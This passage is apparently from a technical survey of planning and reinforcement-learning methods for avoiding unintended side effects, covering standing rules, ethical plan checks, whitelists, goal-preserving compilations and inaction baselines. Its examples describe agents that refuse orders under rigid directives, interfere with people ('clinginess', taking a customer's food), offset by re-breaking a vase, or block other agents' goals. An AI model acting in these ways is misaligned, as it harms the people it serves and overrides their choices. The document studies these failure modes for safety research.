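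A compiler that first lists every action for every combination of objects can produce a problem orders of magnitude larger than the original. In one of Mantenoglou and colleagues' examples, the agent can lift a tower of two blocks at a time, which creates a separate action for every ordered pair of blocks. Their two compilers work on the general action descriptions instead. They produce far shorter files, and planning performance remains competitive. This matters for side effects because a model detailed enough to reveal them is likely to have many objects.

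Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, looked at the simplest case, a single condition that must be false in every state, including the first. They compared several ways of enforcing it on 573 solvable problems, with half an hour for each. The planner solved only 43 with the obvious compilation, which adds the negated condition to every action's preconditions. It solved 271 without compilation, when it discarded any state in which the condition was true.

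They then tried to recognise earlier when a state could not lead to an acceptable plan. They define a trap as a set of states from which no path reaches the goal without making the forbidden condition true. In the robot's house with the dining room locked, the hall and the kitchen form a trap while the vase is whole, since the only way on is through the corridor. A planner that has identified a trap can stop exploring as soon as it enters one. This only slightly increased the number of solvable problems it solved, to 279. But of 290 problems that had no acceptable plan, the planner proved this for 139, compared with 83 when it only discarded forbidden states.

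The second result probably matters more to anyone who relies on such rules. Strict rules will make some jobs impossible, and a planner that can prove a job is impossible can tell the user straight away that it requires breaking a rule. Without a proof, the user learns only that the program ran out of time.

### Refusing an order while carrying it out

All these methods assume that the world does not change while the planner works. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) applies standing rules to agents that plan and act at the same time in a changing world. The program uses hierarchical task network planning, in which the planner breaks a large task into smaller ones, using recipes supplied in the model, until it reaches single actions.

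The rules, called directives, are tests that are true when a state is unacceptable, such as when a drone is inside a danger zone. Before each action, the agent tests the current state and then the state it expects next. If either state is unacceptable, the agent calls a repair procedure written for that domain. For example, a drone about to fly down into a danger zone picks the move that ends closest to its destination from those that stay outside the zone.

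Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested three versions of an agent in a 20-by-20 grid with ten danger zones, which in most runs jumped to new places at random. In each episode, five drones each had to reach a destination before using up a fixed allowance of points. The version that ignored the directives got two or three drones to their destinations on average and broke directives four to six times per episode. The version that stopped whenever its next step would break a directive got 2 to 2.5 there, and the version that looked for a way round got 4 to 4.5 there, both with no violations.

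The experiment made a perfect safety record fairly easy to achieve. Danger zones never appeared on top of a drone and always had gaps between them, so looking one step ahead was enough. It wouldn't be enough in the robot's house, where the model has no moves for going back. The robot would correctly avoid the corridor and enter the kitchen, then get stuck because the dining room was locked. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that an agent must look further ahead in domains where it can't retrace its steps.

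When no acceptable route exists, the agent disobeys. In a second test, a game character with a rule against fighting monsters abandons an order to collect gold if a monster is standing on it. Weld and Etzioni likewise gave dont-disturb priority over orders. Unlike dont-disturb, directives test states without considering what was true at the start, so they can conflict. When two are violated at once, the program arbitrarily picks one to deal with. The researchers leave open where directives come from. They suggest that future versions should explain a refusal and let the user override it, which would help when a rule proves too strict.

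### Judging a finished plan by ethical principles

A rule about the vase treats every way of breaking it alike. Many people think it also matters whether a harm was a means to someone's goal or only a side effect. Philosophers call one version of this idea the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen but unintended result of doing good, even if causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

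*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns this and five other principles into tests that a program can run on a finished plan. The modeller first assigns a negative number to each morally bad action or fact, a positive number to each good one and zero to each neutral one. The model can also include events that happen by themselves at set times.

Lindner and colleagues use two well-known dilemmas about a runaway trolley as examples. In one, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In the other, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. The goal in both cases is that the five survive, so the single death counts as a side effect. Lindner and colleagues separate the cases with a counterfactual test. A fact is a means to a goal if removing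 that fact from the effects of some set of actions in the plan would make the goal fail. The large man's death is a means because, if the push didn't leave him dead on the track, the trolley would run on and kill the five. The death on the side track isn't a means, since the five would still be alive if the diverted trolley didn't kill that person.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull lever? | Push man? | Difficulty of checking |
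|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher total value | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping any part of the plan would not remove a harm present at the end | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any harm present at the end | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
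| No instrumental harm | no harm present at the end is a means to the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes five tests, including the deontological and instrumental ones | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

The other three tests for double effect are that the goal contains something good, that it contains nothing bad, and that the final state has a positive total value.

The last column gives the worst case. The deontological check reads through the plan once. The three co-NP-complete checks can require the program to consider every subset of the plan's actions or effects, because harm may depend on a combination of steps. For example, if a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, the object stays visible when either light is removed, so the program must remove both to find that light was the means. A plan of 20 actions has 1,048,576 subsets,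 and no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. The PSPACE-complete checks are as hard as planning itself, since the program has to compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. Lindner and colleagues published the journal version as *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans* (2020).

The number of subsets is less of a problem for short plans. The robot's two-step trip through the corridor has only four subsets, and the do-no-harm check rejects the plan immediately because skipping the first move would leave the vase whole. The kitchen plan passes because its final state includes nothing bad.

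Double effect permits the corridor plan, which breaks the vase, even though the kitchen route would do no damage. Suppose reaching the study is worth 5, a broken vase is worth −1 and everything else is neutral. No action is bad in itself, the goal is good, breaking the vase isn't a means to it, and the total is 4, so the plan passes all five tests. None of the tests depends on whether the harm was avoidable. Ordinary household side effects are almost never means to anything, so the distinction between means and side effects permits most of what the owner would complain about. Do no harm is closer to what the owner wants, though double effect may be useful for deciding what to do when every plan harms something.

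Lindner and colleagues compare their do-no-harm principle with Weld and Etzioni's rules. If a vase was already broken, a robot could glue it together and smash it again without violating dont-disturb, because that rule protects only what was true at the start. The do-no-harm principle forbids this, because the vase would stay mended if the robot didn't smash it again. But the principle applies only to the final state, so it permits damage that a plan later repairs, unless the modeller adds a permanent fact recording that the damage occurred.

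*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) had already formalised the doctrine in a more expressive logic, partly because experiments suggest that people's judgements follow it whatever ethical theory they hold. Lindner and colleagues object that this earlier version doesn't allow a combination of actions to be a cause. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) tried several ways of generating plans that satisfy the "do no harm" principle from the outset, rather than producing plans and then rejecting them. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) uses the same tests to explain to people why a plan is impermissible, for instance because it involves lying and lying is bad.

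### Who thinks of the rules

The common objection to setting rules in advance is that somebody must think of them first. This also applies to the ethical checks, because a person still has to assign a negative value to the broken vase. An owner who forgets to mention the vase in the goal may well forget it when setting the rules or values.

Weld and Etzioni favour standing rules because an owner writes each rule once and it applies to every order. They considered building safe reactions into an agent separately for each task, but rejected this because a general-purpose agent has too many tasks and users differ in what they consider harmful. With ten rules and a hundred possible errands, the owner writes ten rules instead of checking a hundred goals for ten possible omissions each. Rules can also contain variables, so "No fragile object breaks" protects even a lamp that the owner bought yesterday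 and never thought about in connection with the robot.

Such rules work well for familiar kinds of harm, such as lost files and broken objects. They still depend on the model, which has to label the lamp as fragile. If a program has learned the model from action traces and its predicates have no names, the owner may be unable to write the rule. General rules also ignore differences in value, so the backup rule protects a user's thesis and a worthless temporary file equally. Weld and Etzioni ask whether a planner could weigh such things against each other without heavy computation.

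Another option is to list acceptable changes and discourage all others. The post *Worrying about the Vase* (TurnTrout, 2018) proposes this for learning agents and calls it whitelisting. The agent keeps probabilities for what each object around it is. If an action shifts those probabilities, say from "vase" to "broken pieces", the agent receives a penalty in proportion to the shift, unless that kind of change is on the list. The list comes from examples of acceptable behaviour. Each entry applies in one direction only, so permission to turn broken pieces into a vase wouldn't include permission to do the reverse.

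TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with a whitelist finished every level without a side effect when its perception had reasonable levels of noise.

In the strict version for a STRIPS model, the planner discards any action that changes an unlisted fluent. If the list contains only the robot's location, the planner discards the corridor move because it deletes "vase intact", and nobody had to think of vases. If the list's author forgets doors, the robot will refuse to open one, which is annoying but breaks nothing. TurnTrout suggests that an agent could ask for permission when one unlisted change keeps blocking otherwise good plans.

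A whitelist can still miss harm that the agent's categories don't capture. TurnTrout's example is passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, which destroys the data but leaves an object that still looks like a hard drive. An agent may also change its categories. If it starts to classify a tiled floor as separate tiles, taking the floor apart may no longer count as a change to any object.

An agent that is penalised for every unlisted change around it has a reason to stop other people from making such changes, or even to lock objects away. TurnTrout calls this clinginess. Weld and Etzioni considered deliberately giving an agent a similar duty, with rules requiring it to clean up after other people and prevent their mistakes. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, and noted that it might undo work people wanted if it didn't know what they were trying to do.

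A detailed model also makes for a long whitelist, because someone has to permit every trivial change before the robot can move freely.

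## Plans that change few facts and keep other agents' options open

A planner can also work without a list of permitted or forbidden changes by treating every change outside the goal as slightly undesirable and looking for the plan that makes the fewest. Klassen and colleagues showed how to do this for STRIPS in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They also argued that many side effects are bad because they hinder other agents, which counting changes can't detect, so they added two measures of what other agents can still do after the plan ends. They compiled all three measures into ordinary planning problems with action costs.

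### Counting changed facts

A planner can limit side effects by preferring the plan whose final state is closest to the initial state under a chosen distance. In STRIPS, the obvious distance is the number of changed fluents outside the goal. Klassen and colleagues call these changes fluent side effects, and they call a plan fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer of them.

To find such plans they use soft goals, facts that a planner should achieve if it can but may give up at a price. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define the utility of a plan π as the total value of the soft goals it achieves, minus its cost:

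u(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π)

The sum covers every soft goal p that is true at the end. Researchers had built special planners for such problems, and Keyder and Geffner showed that ordinary ones are enough. For every soft goal, their compiler adds a dummy goal that every plan must achieve, and two ways to achieve it. "Collect" is free but requires p to be true. "Forgo" is possible only when p is false, and it costs u(p). If π′ is the compiled version of π, then

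c(π′) = (total value of all soft goals) − u(π)

The total is the same for every plan, so the compiled plan with the lowest cost has the highest utility. Of 180 problems from the soft-goal track of the 2008 International Planning Competition, the track's winner solved 71, while an ordinary planner solved 78 in their compiled form.

Klassen and colleagues give every fluent outside the goal a soft goal worth 1, namely to keep its initial value. A plan for the compiled problem has three stages:

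1. The robot carries out ordinary actions, which now cost nothing.
2. Once the goal is true, the planner uses an action called "end". No ordinary action is possible after that.
3. The planner must record every fluent outside the goal. If the fluent has its initial value, a "tick" action records it for free. If it has changed, only a "cross" action can record it, at a cost of 1.

The total cost therefore equals the number of fluent side effects. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the lowest-cost plan for the compiled problem always begins with a fluent-preserving plan for the original problem.

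In the robot's house the planner has five fluents to record, since "in study" is the goal.

| Fluent | At the start | After the corridor plan | Cost | After the kitchen plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hall | True | False | 1 | False | 1 |
| In corridor | False | False | 0 | False | 0 |
| In kitchen | False | False | 0 | False | 0 |
| In dining room | False | False | 0 | False | 0 |
| Vase intact | True | False | 1 | True | 0 |
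| Total | | | 2 | | 1 |

The planner chooses the kitchen route, although nobody mentioned the vase. The robot has to leave the hall on either route, so that change adds 1 to both totals and doesn't affect the choice. If someone locks the dining room, the planner chooses the corridor, with a total of 2, whereas under a dont-disturb rule it would return no plan.

Since ordinary moves have zero cost, the planner would also take a detour of a hundred moves to avoid changing a single fluent. If each move cost m, the corridor plan would cost 2m + 2 and the kitchen plan 3m + 1. The kitchen plan would then be better as long as m was below 1, but somebody would have to choose m. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues list action costs among the features their algorithms still need.

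The compilation also creates extra work because the planner could record the five fluents in any of 120 orders with the same result. Klassen and colleagues avoid this by making the planner go through the fluents in one fixed order, a method they take from Keyder and Geffner.

### The count depends on how the model describes the damage

A bigger weakness of counting changed facts is that the count depends on how the modeller divided the world into facts. Suppose the corridor route breaks a vase, and the longer kitchen route leaves wheel marks on some floors. A modeller could divide these two events into facts in several ways.

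| How the model describes the damage | Corridor plan | Kitchen plan | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vase intact" and "floors clean" | 2 | 2 | Either |
| "Vase intact", "corridor free of glass" and "floors clean" | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| "Vase intact", "kitchen floor clean" and "dining room floor clean" | 2 | 3 | Corridor |

The house and the robot are the same in every row. The planner avoids breaking the vase if the model has two fluents for the broken vase, but breaks it to keep the floors clean if the model instead has two fluents for the dirty floors.

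A modeller can correct this with weights, for instance by giving the vase a weight of 10 and a floor a weight of 1, and Klassen and colleagues allow for such a distance function. But someone then has to think of the vase in advance. Learned models such as SIFT's are likely to make the problem worse because they contain duplicate predicates.

The count also ignores everything that happens between the first and last states. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, give the example of a robot that goes out for groceries, leaves the front door open the whole time, and locks it on its return. As a remedy they suggest adding up the distance from the initial state after every action:

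d(s₁, s₀) + d(s₂, s₀) + … + d(sₖ, s₀)

Summing the differences after each action can penalise long plans for their length alone. In the original house, with no wheel marks, the corridor plan differs from the initial state in three fluents after its first move and two after its second (leaving out the goal), for a total of 5. The kitchen plan differs in two, two and one, also for a total of 5, so the sum doesn't distinguish the plan that breaks the vase from the one that doesn't. Klassen and McIlraith suggest also using the sum to break ties between plans that do equally well on their final states, which would be the safer use in this house.

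Klassen and McIlraith also distinguish side effects that occur in every possible plan from those the planner could have avoided. An unavoidable side effect is a landmark, and planners already compute landmarks to guide their search. The two researchers suggest that an undesirable landmark may be a reason not to carry out the order at all.

### Whose options a plan closes off

Klassen and colleagues identify harmful side effects by finding what other agents could do before the plan but can't do after it. In their example, a robot truck that leaks oil shares a grid with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal is to reach a factory, but every cell it touches becomes oily, and the animals can't enter oily cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or a pile of wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, its oil cuts the animals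 off from all three places. The truck can clean up to three cells on the way, but it would have to clean four to keep every goal achievable.

A plan π has a goal side effect on agent i, with respect to a goal Ĝ, if agent i could have reached Ĝ from the initial state but can't reach it from the state π leaves behind. To score a plan, the planner needs a list H of pairs (Ĝ, i), each made up of a possible future goal and the agent that might pursue it, and a weight w for each pair:

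goal score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, i) × [1 if agent i can no longer reach Ĝ after π, otherwise 0]

A plan is goal-preserving if no other plan has a lower score. The listed agents may include the one acting now, so a robot can also protect its own ability to do future jobs. Earlier research on MDPs had considered only the acting agent's future abilities. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put a tool on a high shelf where it can still reach the tool but everyone shorter cannot.

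The weights can express how important it is to keep an option open, even if nobody is likely to use it. They can also be the probabilities that a particular agent will pursue a particular goal next, in which case a goal-preserving plan minimises the chance that the next agent finds its goal out of reach. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 for the tree, 0.5 for the wood and 0.3 for the fountain. With three cells to clean, the truck can keep both of the beaver's goals open and block the fountain, for a score of 0.3, or keep the tree and the fountain open and block the wood, for a score of 0.5. It should choose the first plan because the score is lower. With equal weights, the two plans would tie.

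A plan may also stop another agent's usual way of reaching a goal from working, even if the agent could still reach the goal another way. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect, where the policy is the rule the other agent follows. A plan has this side effect if the policy would have led to the goal before the plan was carried out but no longer does afterwards. A policy-preserving plan minimises the weighted sum of these side effects. Replanning takes effort, and Klassen and McIlraith add that an agent may not know that anyone has interfered with its route.

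| What the truck does | Goals out of reach | Usual routes that no longer work |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the factory | 3 | 3 |
| Cleans cells for the beaver's two goals | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans cells for the tree and the fountain | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but only by a path it wouldn't normally take. A goal side effect always brings a policy side effect, because no policy can lead to an unreachable goal.

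For the robot's house, suppose H contains one pair, an owner who may want to put flowers in the vase. The corridor plan then scores 1 and the kitchen plan 0. The robot's departure from the hall and the wheel marks no longer count, because no goal in H depends on them. But if H contains no goal that involves the vase, the vase loses the protection that simple counting gave it.

### Checking whether a usual route still works

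For policy-preserving plans, the user gives the other agent's route as a plan, and the planner must check whether it would still succeed. The planner could simulate the route each time, but regression lets it check the final state quickly instead. It works backwards from the other agent's goal, as Kumar and colleagues' learner does, to find the facts that must be true before each step. If a step deletes a fact needed later, the route fails.

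Suppose the owner would fill the vase with water, which requires the vase to be intact, and then put the flowers in, which requires it to be full. Working backwards from the goal gives three conditions:

- R₀ = {flowers on display}: nothing is left to do.
- R₁ = {vase full}: the owner only has to put the flowers in.
- R₂ = {vase intact}: the owner has to carry out both steps.

In any state, the owner's policy is to find the lowest-numbered condition that is true and continue from there. If no condition is true, the policy fails.

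The compiled problem is like the one for changed facts, except that the planner records each pair in H instead of each fluent. Recording a pair adds no penalty if any of the conditions R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on is true. Otherwise, it adds a penalty equal to the pair's weight. The kitchen plan avoids the penalty because it leaves R₂ true, but the corridor plan incurs it because it leaves none of the conditions true.

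Klassen and McIlraith's 2021 version accepted only the last condition, the one for the whole plan. A robot that helpfully filled the vase could have counted as interfering with the owner's plan if the filling step required an empty vase. The policy version avoids this because the owner can skip that step.

### Checking whether a goal is still within reach

Goal-preserving plans are harder to find, because no ready-made route exists to check. The planner has to look for one on the other agent's behalf. Klassen and colleagues build this search into the compiled problem, so that a single long plan contains the truck's actions followed by a series of trial runs by the animals:

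1. The truck acts until it reaches the factory.
2. A "clone" action saves a copy of every fluent's current value.
3. A "reset" action restores the saved state and hands control to the beaver. The planner moves the beaver to the tree and ticks that goal for free.
4. Another reset puts everything back, and the planner tries to get the beaver to the wood. If it can't, it marks the goal with a cross and pays the weight.
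5. After a third reset, the planner does the same with the raccoon and the fountain.

The resets make every trial start from the exact state the truck left, so the beaver's trip to the tree cannot affect its chances of reaching the wood.

The planner can use the cross at any time without proving that a goal is out of reach. But the cross adds a penalty and the tick doesn't, so the optimal plan uses a cross only where no successful trial exists. The penalty therefore favours truck actions that make the later trials succeed.

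Klassen and McIlraith's earlier design gave each listed goal its own copy of the world and had the acting agent change all the copies in parallel. With six fluents and three goals, that takes 24 fluents, not counting bookkeeping. Saving and restoring a single copy takes 12 fluents, regardless of the number of goals. However, the clone and reset actions need conditional effects ("if f is true now, record that f was true"), which not every planner can handle.

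### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested their methods on the wildlife grid and on three domains from the International Planning Competition, which they adapted so that several agents share each world. The agents are aircraft that carry passengers in zenotravel, hoists that move crates in storage, and robots that paint floors in floortile. The robots can't stand on painted tiles. Klassen and colleagues picked these domains because the agents can interfere with one another. They wrote the lists of goals and routes by hand and set every weight to 1.

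The results below are totals over the ten distinct problems, leaving out two enlarged copies of one of them. Times exclude compilation.

| Type of plan | Facts changed | Usual routes broken (of 52) | Goals out of reach (of 27) | Planning time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.5 s |
| Fewest changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6.2 to 20.2 s |
| Policy-preserving | – | 11 | – | 4.9 to 10.4 s |
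| Goal-preserving | – | – | 1 | 14.1 to 97.2 s |

Changing fewer facts helped the other agents only a little, but planning around their usual routes helped them a lot. The evidence on preserving goals is weaker than it appears from the totals, because ordinary plans made a goal unreachable in only three of the ten problems, which left a goal-preserving planner nothing to improve in the other seven.

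In the wildlife grid, the ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan that changed the fewest facts changed 13 and still blocked all three goals, perhaps because a clean cell in an unused corner lowers the count as much as a clean cell on the beaver's path. The goal-preserving plan blocked only one goal, the fewest possible with three cells to clean, but planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

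The number of facts a plan changes is an unreliable guide to whether other agents can still achieve their goals. In one floortile problem, the ordinary plan changed six facts and left every listed goal achievable, while the plan with the fewest changes altered only two facts but blocked a goal. This could happen, for example, if a robot returned to its starting tile to reduce the number of changes and ended up in another robot's only path. The goal-preserving plan for the same problem blocked no goals. In one of the storage problems, by contrast, the ordinary plan blocked two goals and the plan with the fewest changes blocked none, although it still changed ten facts.

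Klassen and colleagues then added irrelevant objects to this storage problem, duplicating everything except the hoists once or twice. The number of side effects stayed the same, but the time, including compilation, changed.

| Copies of each object | Ordinary planning | Fewest changed facts | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 s | 7.9 s | 6.6 s | 17.1 s |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 54.2 s | 58.8 s | 31.1 s |
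| 3 | 0.4 s | 213.3 s | 209.6 s | 102.2 s |

Tripling the number of objects made the search for a plan that changes the fewest facts 27 times slower, while ordinary planning took no longer. This is a serious limitation for methods that are meant for detailed models. Part of the slowdown occurs because the program lists every action for every combination of objects before it compiles anything. Klassen and colleagues suggest compiling the general action descriptions instead, as Mantenoglou and colleagues later did for PDDL3 constraints.

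### What a list of other agents' goals leaves out

Klassen and colleagues wrote their list H by hand, and in the position paper they suggest that programs could learn such lists from data. Klassen and McIlraith point out that many goals recur, and that a library robot can safely assume that visitors will want to borrow books. In principle, including every possible goal in H would remove the guesswork, but even 20 fluents allow over a million goals, and weighting them all equally would again make the result depend on the modeller's choice of fluents.

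An incomplete list leaves some goals unprotected, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may also disrupt its surroundings further in order to protect the goals on the list. For example, a truck that detours to spare the beaver could spread oil across the path of a fox that was left off the list.

The definitions also treat a goal as either reachable or unreachable. If the robot leaves the screwdriver on the roof, anyone with a ladder can still get it, so the plan has no goal side effect. Klassen and colleagues mention that a different definition could count the extra effort the other agent needs.

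All the methods assume that the other agents wait until the robot's plan is over, like roommates who cook one after another, where whoever cooks first should leave the kitchen usable for the next. The methods consider only the next person to act, and they consider each possible next person separately. Suppose the fridge holds two eggs, two roommates each want one, and the robot uses one for a cake. Either roommate could still have an egg, so neither goal counts as out of reach, even though one of them will go without. The methods do not cover agents that act at the same time as the robot. For that case, Klassen and colleagues point to research on "social laws", which restrict when agents may take certain actions so that they don't block one another's plans.

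### Turning the method against other agents

A planner that can work out how to preserve other agents' options can also work out how to remove them. Klassen and colleagues raise this in their ethical statement and compare it to Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and tries to make a follower's goal impossible or as difficult as possible to reach. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, note that this kind of planning is useful in computer security, where the two sides are opponents.

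Swapping the costs in the goal-preserving compilation would not be enough. A cross requires no proof, so if crosses had zero cost, the planner would mark every goal as out of reach without blocking anything. The planner can help the beaver by finding one route that works, but to hinder the beaver it has to make sure that every route fails. Behnke and Steinmetz's results reflect this difference. When plans can have any length, Stackelberg planning is PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary planning. When plan length must be polynomial in the size of the problem, ordinary planning is NP-complete, but Stackelberg planning is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. This added difficulty gives the victim little protection if its habits are known, because regression makes it just as easy to check that a usual route fails as that it works.

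### Later work on larger problems

The work that scales better mostly comes from a group of roboticists at George Mason University, who measure side effects by the extra cost they add to later tasks. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives one task after another and doesn't know what the next will be. If someone asks it to clear the dining table, the quickest plan may be to put a dirty plate on the desk. That makes the desk harder to use and the plate harder to wash later. The robot therefore chooses the final state s that minimises

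(cost of reaching s) + Σ P(τ) × (cost of task τ starting from s)

Here P(τ) is the probability that τ is the next task. The sum resembles the goal score with probabilities as weights, but it measures how much harder each task becomes, not just whether it stays possible. Solving every possible task for every candidate state would take too long, so Dhakal and colleagues train a neural network in advance to estimate the sum. Their planner reduced total costs by 5 per cent in a simple world of blocks.

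*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) extended the method to simulated homes and a restaurant. The planner generates a limited number of candidate plans by adding small extra requirements to the task, such as leaving a cup clean, and picks the one with the lowest estimated total cost. Costs fell by 5.38 per cent in the homes and 31.5 per cent in the restaurant. Both systems consider only the robot's own future tasks.

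*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) describes a planner that also accounts for the other robots. Each robot has its own network, trained on the tasks it might receive, and the planner adds up the networks' estimates. In the paper's restaurant example, only the cook can use the stove, only the cleaner can wash dishes and only the server can serve meals. A robot that finds an object in a place or condition it can't deal with must ask another for help, which adds 100 seconds. When the cleaner has to clear a table, an ordinary planner has it put the dirty bowl on the nearest counter, while the courteous planner has it wash the bowl and leave it at the sink, where the other robots can use it.

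| Setting | Saving compared with ordinary planning | Saving compared with anticipating only one's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Home, two robots | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Restaurant, three robots | 20.5% | 6.7% |

The right-hand column shows the part of the gain that comes from considering others, which depends on how much trouble the robots can cause one another. When Talukder and colleagues made help free, considering others brought no gain.

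In homes with up to 50 objects and about 4,760 possible actions, the planner took 17 to 31 seconds per task. This was about a seventh of the time it needed when it calculated the future costs exactly, and its plans were nearly as good. It handles much larger problems than the compilations, though an ordinary planner needed only 0.1 seconds. Unlike a compilation, it does not guarantee the best plan its model allows, because it considers only the candidates it has generated and uses an estimate to choose among them.

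Talukder and colleagues criticise the compilation approach for including only one future goal per agent. The criticism isn't quite fair, because H can hold any number of goals for each agent, weighted by probability. Their own formula also extends only one task ahead for each robot, although they test it over sequences of up to 30 tasks. Like the roommates in the kitchen, their robots act one at a time.

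Measuring side effects by future cost also misses some damage. If no robot's task involves the vase, breaking it adds nothing to any robot's costs, so the planner will take the corridor and break it. The method is better suited to a workplace where every robot's duties are known than to a home where people value things they never use.

### Benchmarks that assume the goal is complete

Planning researchers have no standard test for which of these methods is safest. The competition's benchmarks treat every model and goal as complete, so a planner that breaks the vase is not penalised. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues call for safety benchmarks in symbolic planning like those for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

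The competition's soft-goal problems don't test whether planners avoid unspecified side effects, because they give the planner every preference together with its value. Such a test would need a second list of wishes, hidden from the planner, that the organisers use for scoring. For now, researchers build their own tests. Klassen and colleagues scored their goal-preserving plans on the same lists of goals they had given the planner, and Talukder and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same kinds of duties they had used to train the networks. Neither experiment measured how plans affect people whose wishes nobody wrote down.

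## Comparing the outcome with what would have happened anyway

A planner that counts changed facts attributes every difference between the states before and after the plan to the robot. But in a real house, people eat lunch, the post arrives and candles burn down while the robot works. A robot that loses reward for these changes has the same reason to be clingy as the agents TurnTrout described. It may, for example, take lunch away from a person about to eat it.

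Klassen and colleagues accept that minimising change is naive when the world can change without the agent, and point out that this flaw doesn't show in classical planning, which assumes that only the agent changes anything. Without that assumption, a planner has to compare the outcome with what would have happened anyway. Researchers call the state used for comparison the baseline, and most work on choosing one comes from reinforcement learning.

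### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the design of a side-effect penalty into two choices: a baseline state s′, and a measure d of how far the actual state is from it. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task and β sets how much side effects matter. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the lost eggs, while the small gain from a shorter path won't outweigh a lost vase.

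They compare three baselines:

- Starting state: the state of the world when the agent began.
- Inaction from the start: the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing at all.
- Stepwise inaction: the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had taken all its earlier ones.

Krakovna and colleagues test these with two conveyor-belt puzzles, which can be combined into one example. A belt in a restaurant carries sushi towards a customer and a vase towards the end of the belt. If nobody intervenes, the customer eats the sushi and the vase falls off and breaks. The robot's task is to lift the vase off the belt, and it receives its reward as soon as it does.

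Let d be the number of differences in two facts, "vase intact" and "sushi uneaten", after the belt has finished running. For stepwise inaction, the table gives the total number of differences between taking each action and doing nothing at that moment, with the belt running on in both cases.

| What the robot does | Result | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
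| Lifts the vase off and stops | Vase intact, sushi eaten | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifts the vase off and takes the sushi | Vase intact, sushi uneaten | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lifts the vase off and puts it back | Vase broken, sushi eaten | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot does best by taking the customer's food, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call interference. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the robot does best by collecting its reward and then returning the vase to the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. They call this offsetting. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to prevent offsetting. Under that baseline, the robot is penalised once for moving the vase and would be penalised again for putting it back, so it takes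 the vase off the belt and leaves it off.

### Damage that comes later

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so an immediate comparison finds no damage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also starts with the vase on the belt, so the comparison misses the damage again. The remedy is to simulate both acting and not acting further into the future, with the robot doing nothing after the first step, as in the table. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later moments.

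Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step doesn't prevent every side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. From then on the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. A measure that counts changes in both directions would even penalise the agent for shutting it. If the comparison is with inaction from the start, where nobody opened the door, the agent has a reason to shut it.

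Shutting the door is also a form of offsetting, but one the owner wants. Krakovna and colleagues argue that undoing an effect is bad only if the effect was part of the task. They recommend comparing outcomes with inaction from the start, and rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe, not just for lifting it. A STRIPS goal already works this way, since it has to be true at the end of the plan. But if the goal were just "vase off the belt", the planner could lift the vase off and then smash it without penalty, because the vase would have broken anyway.

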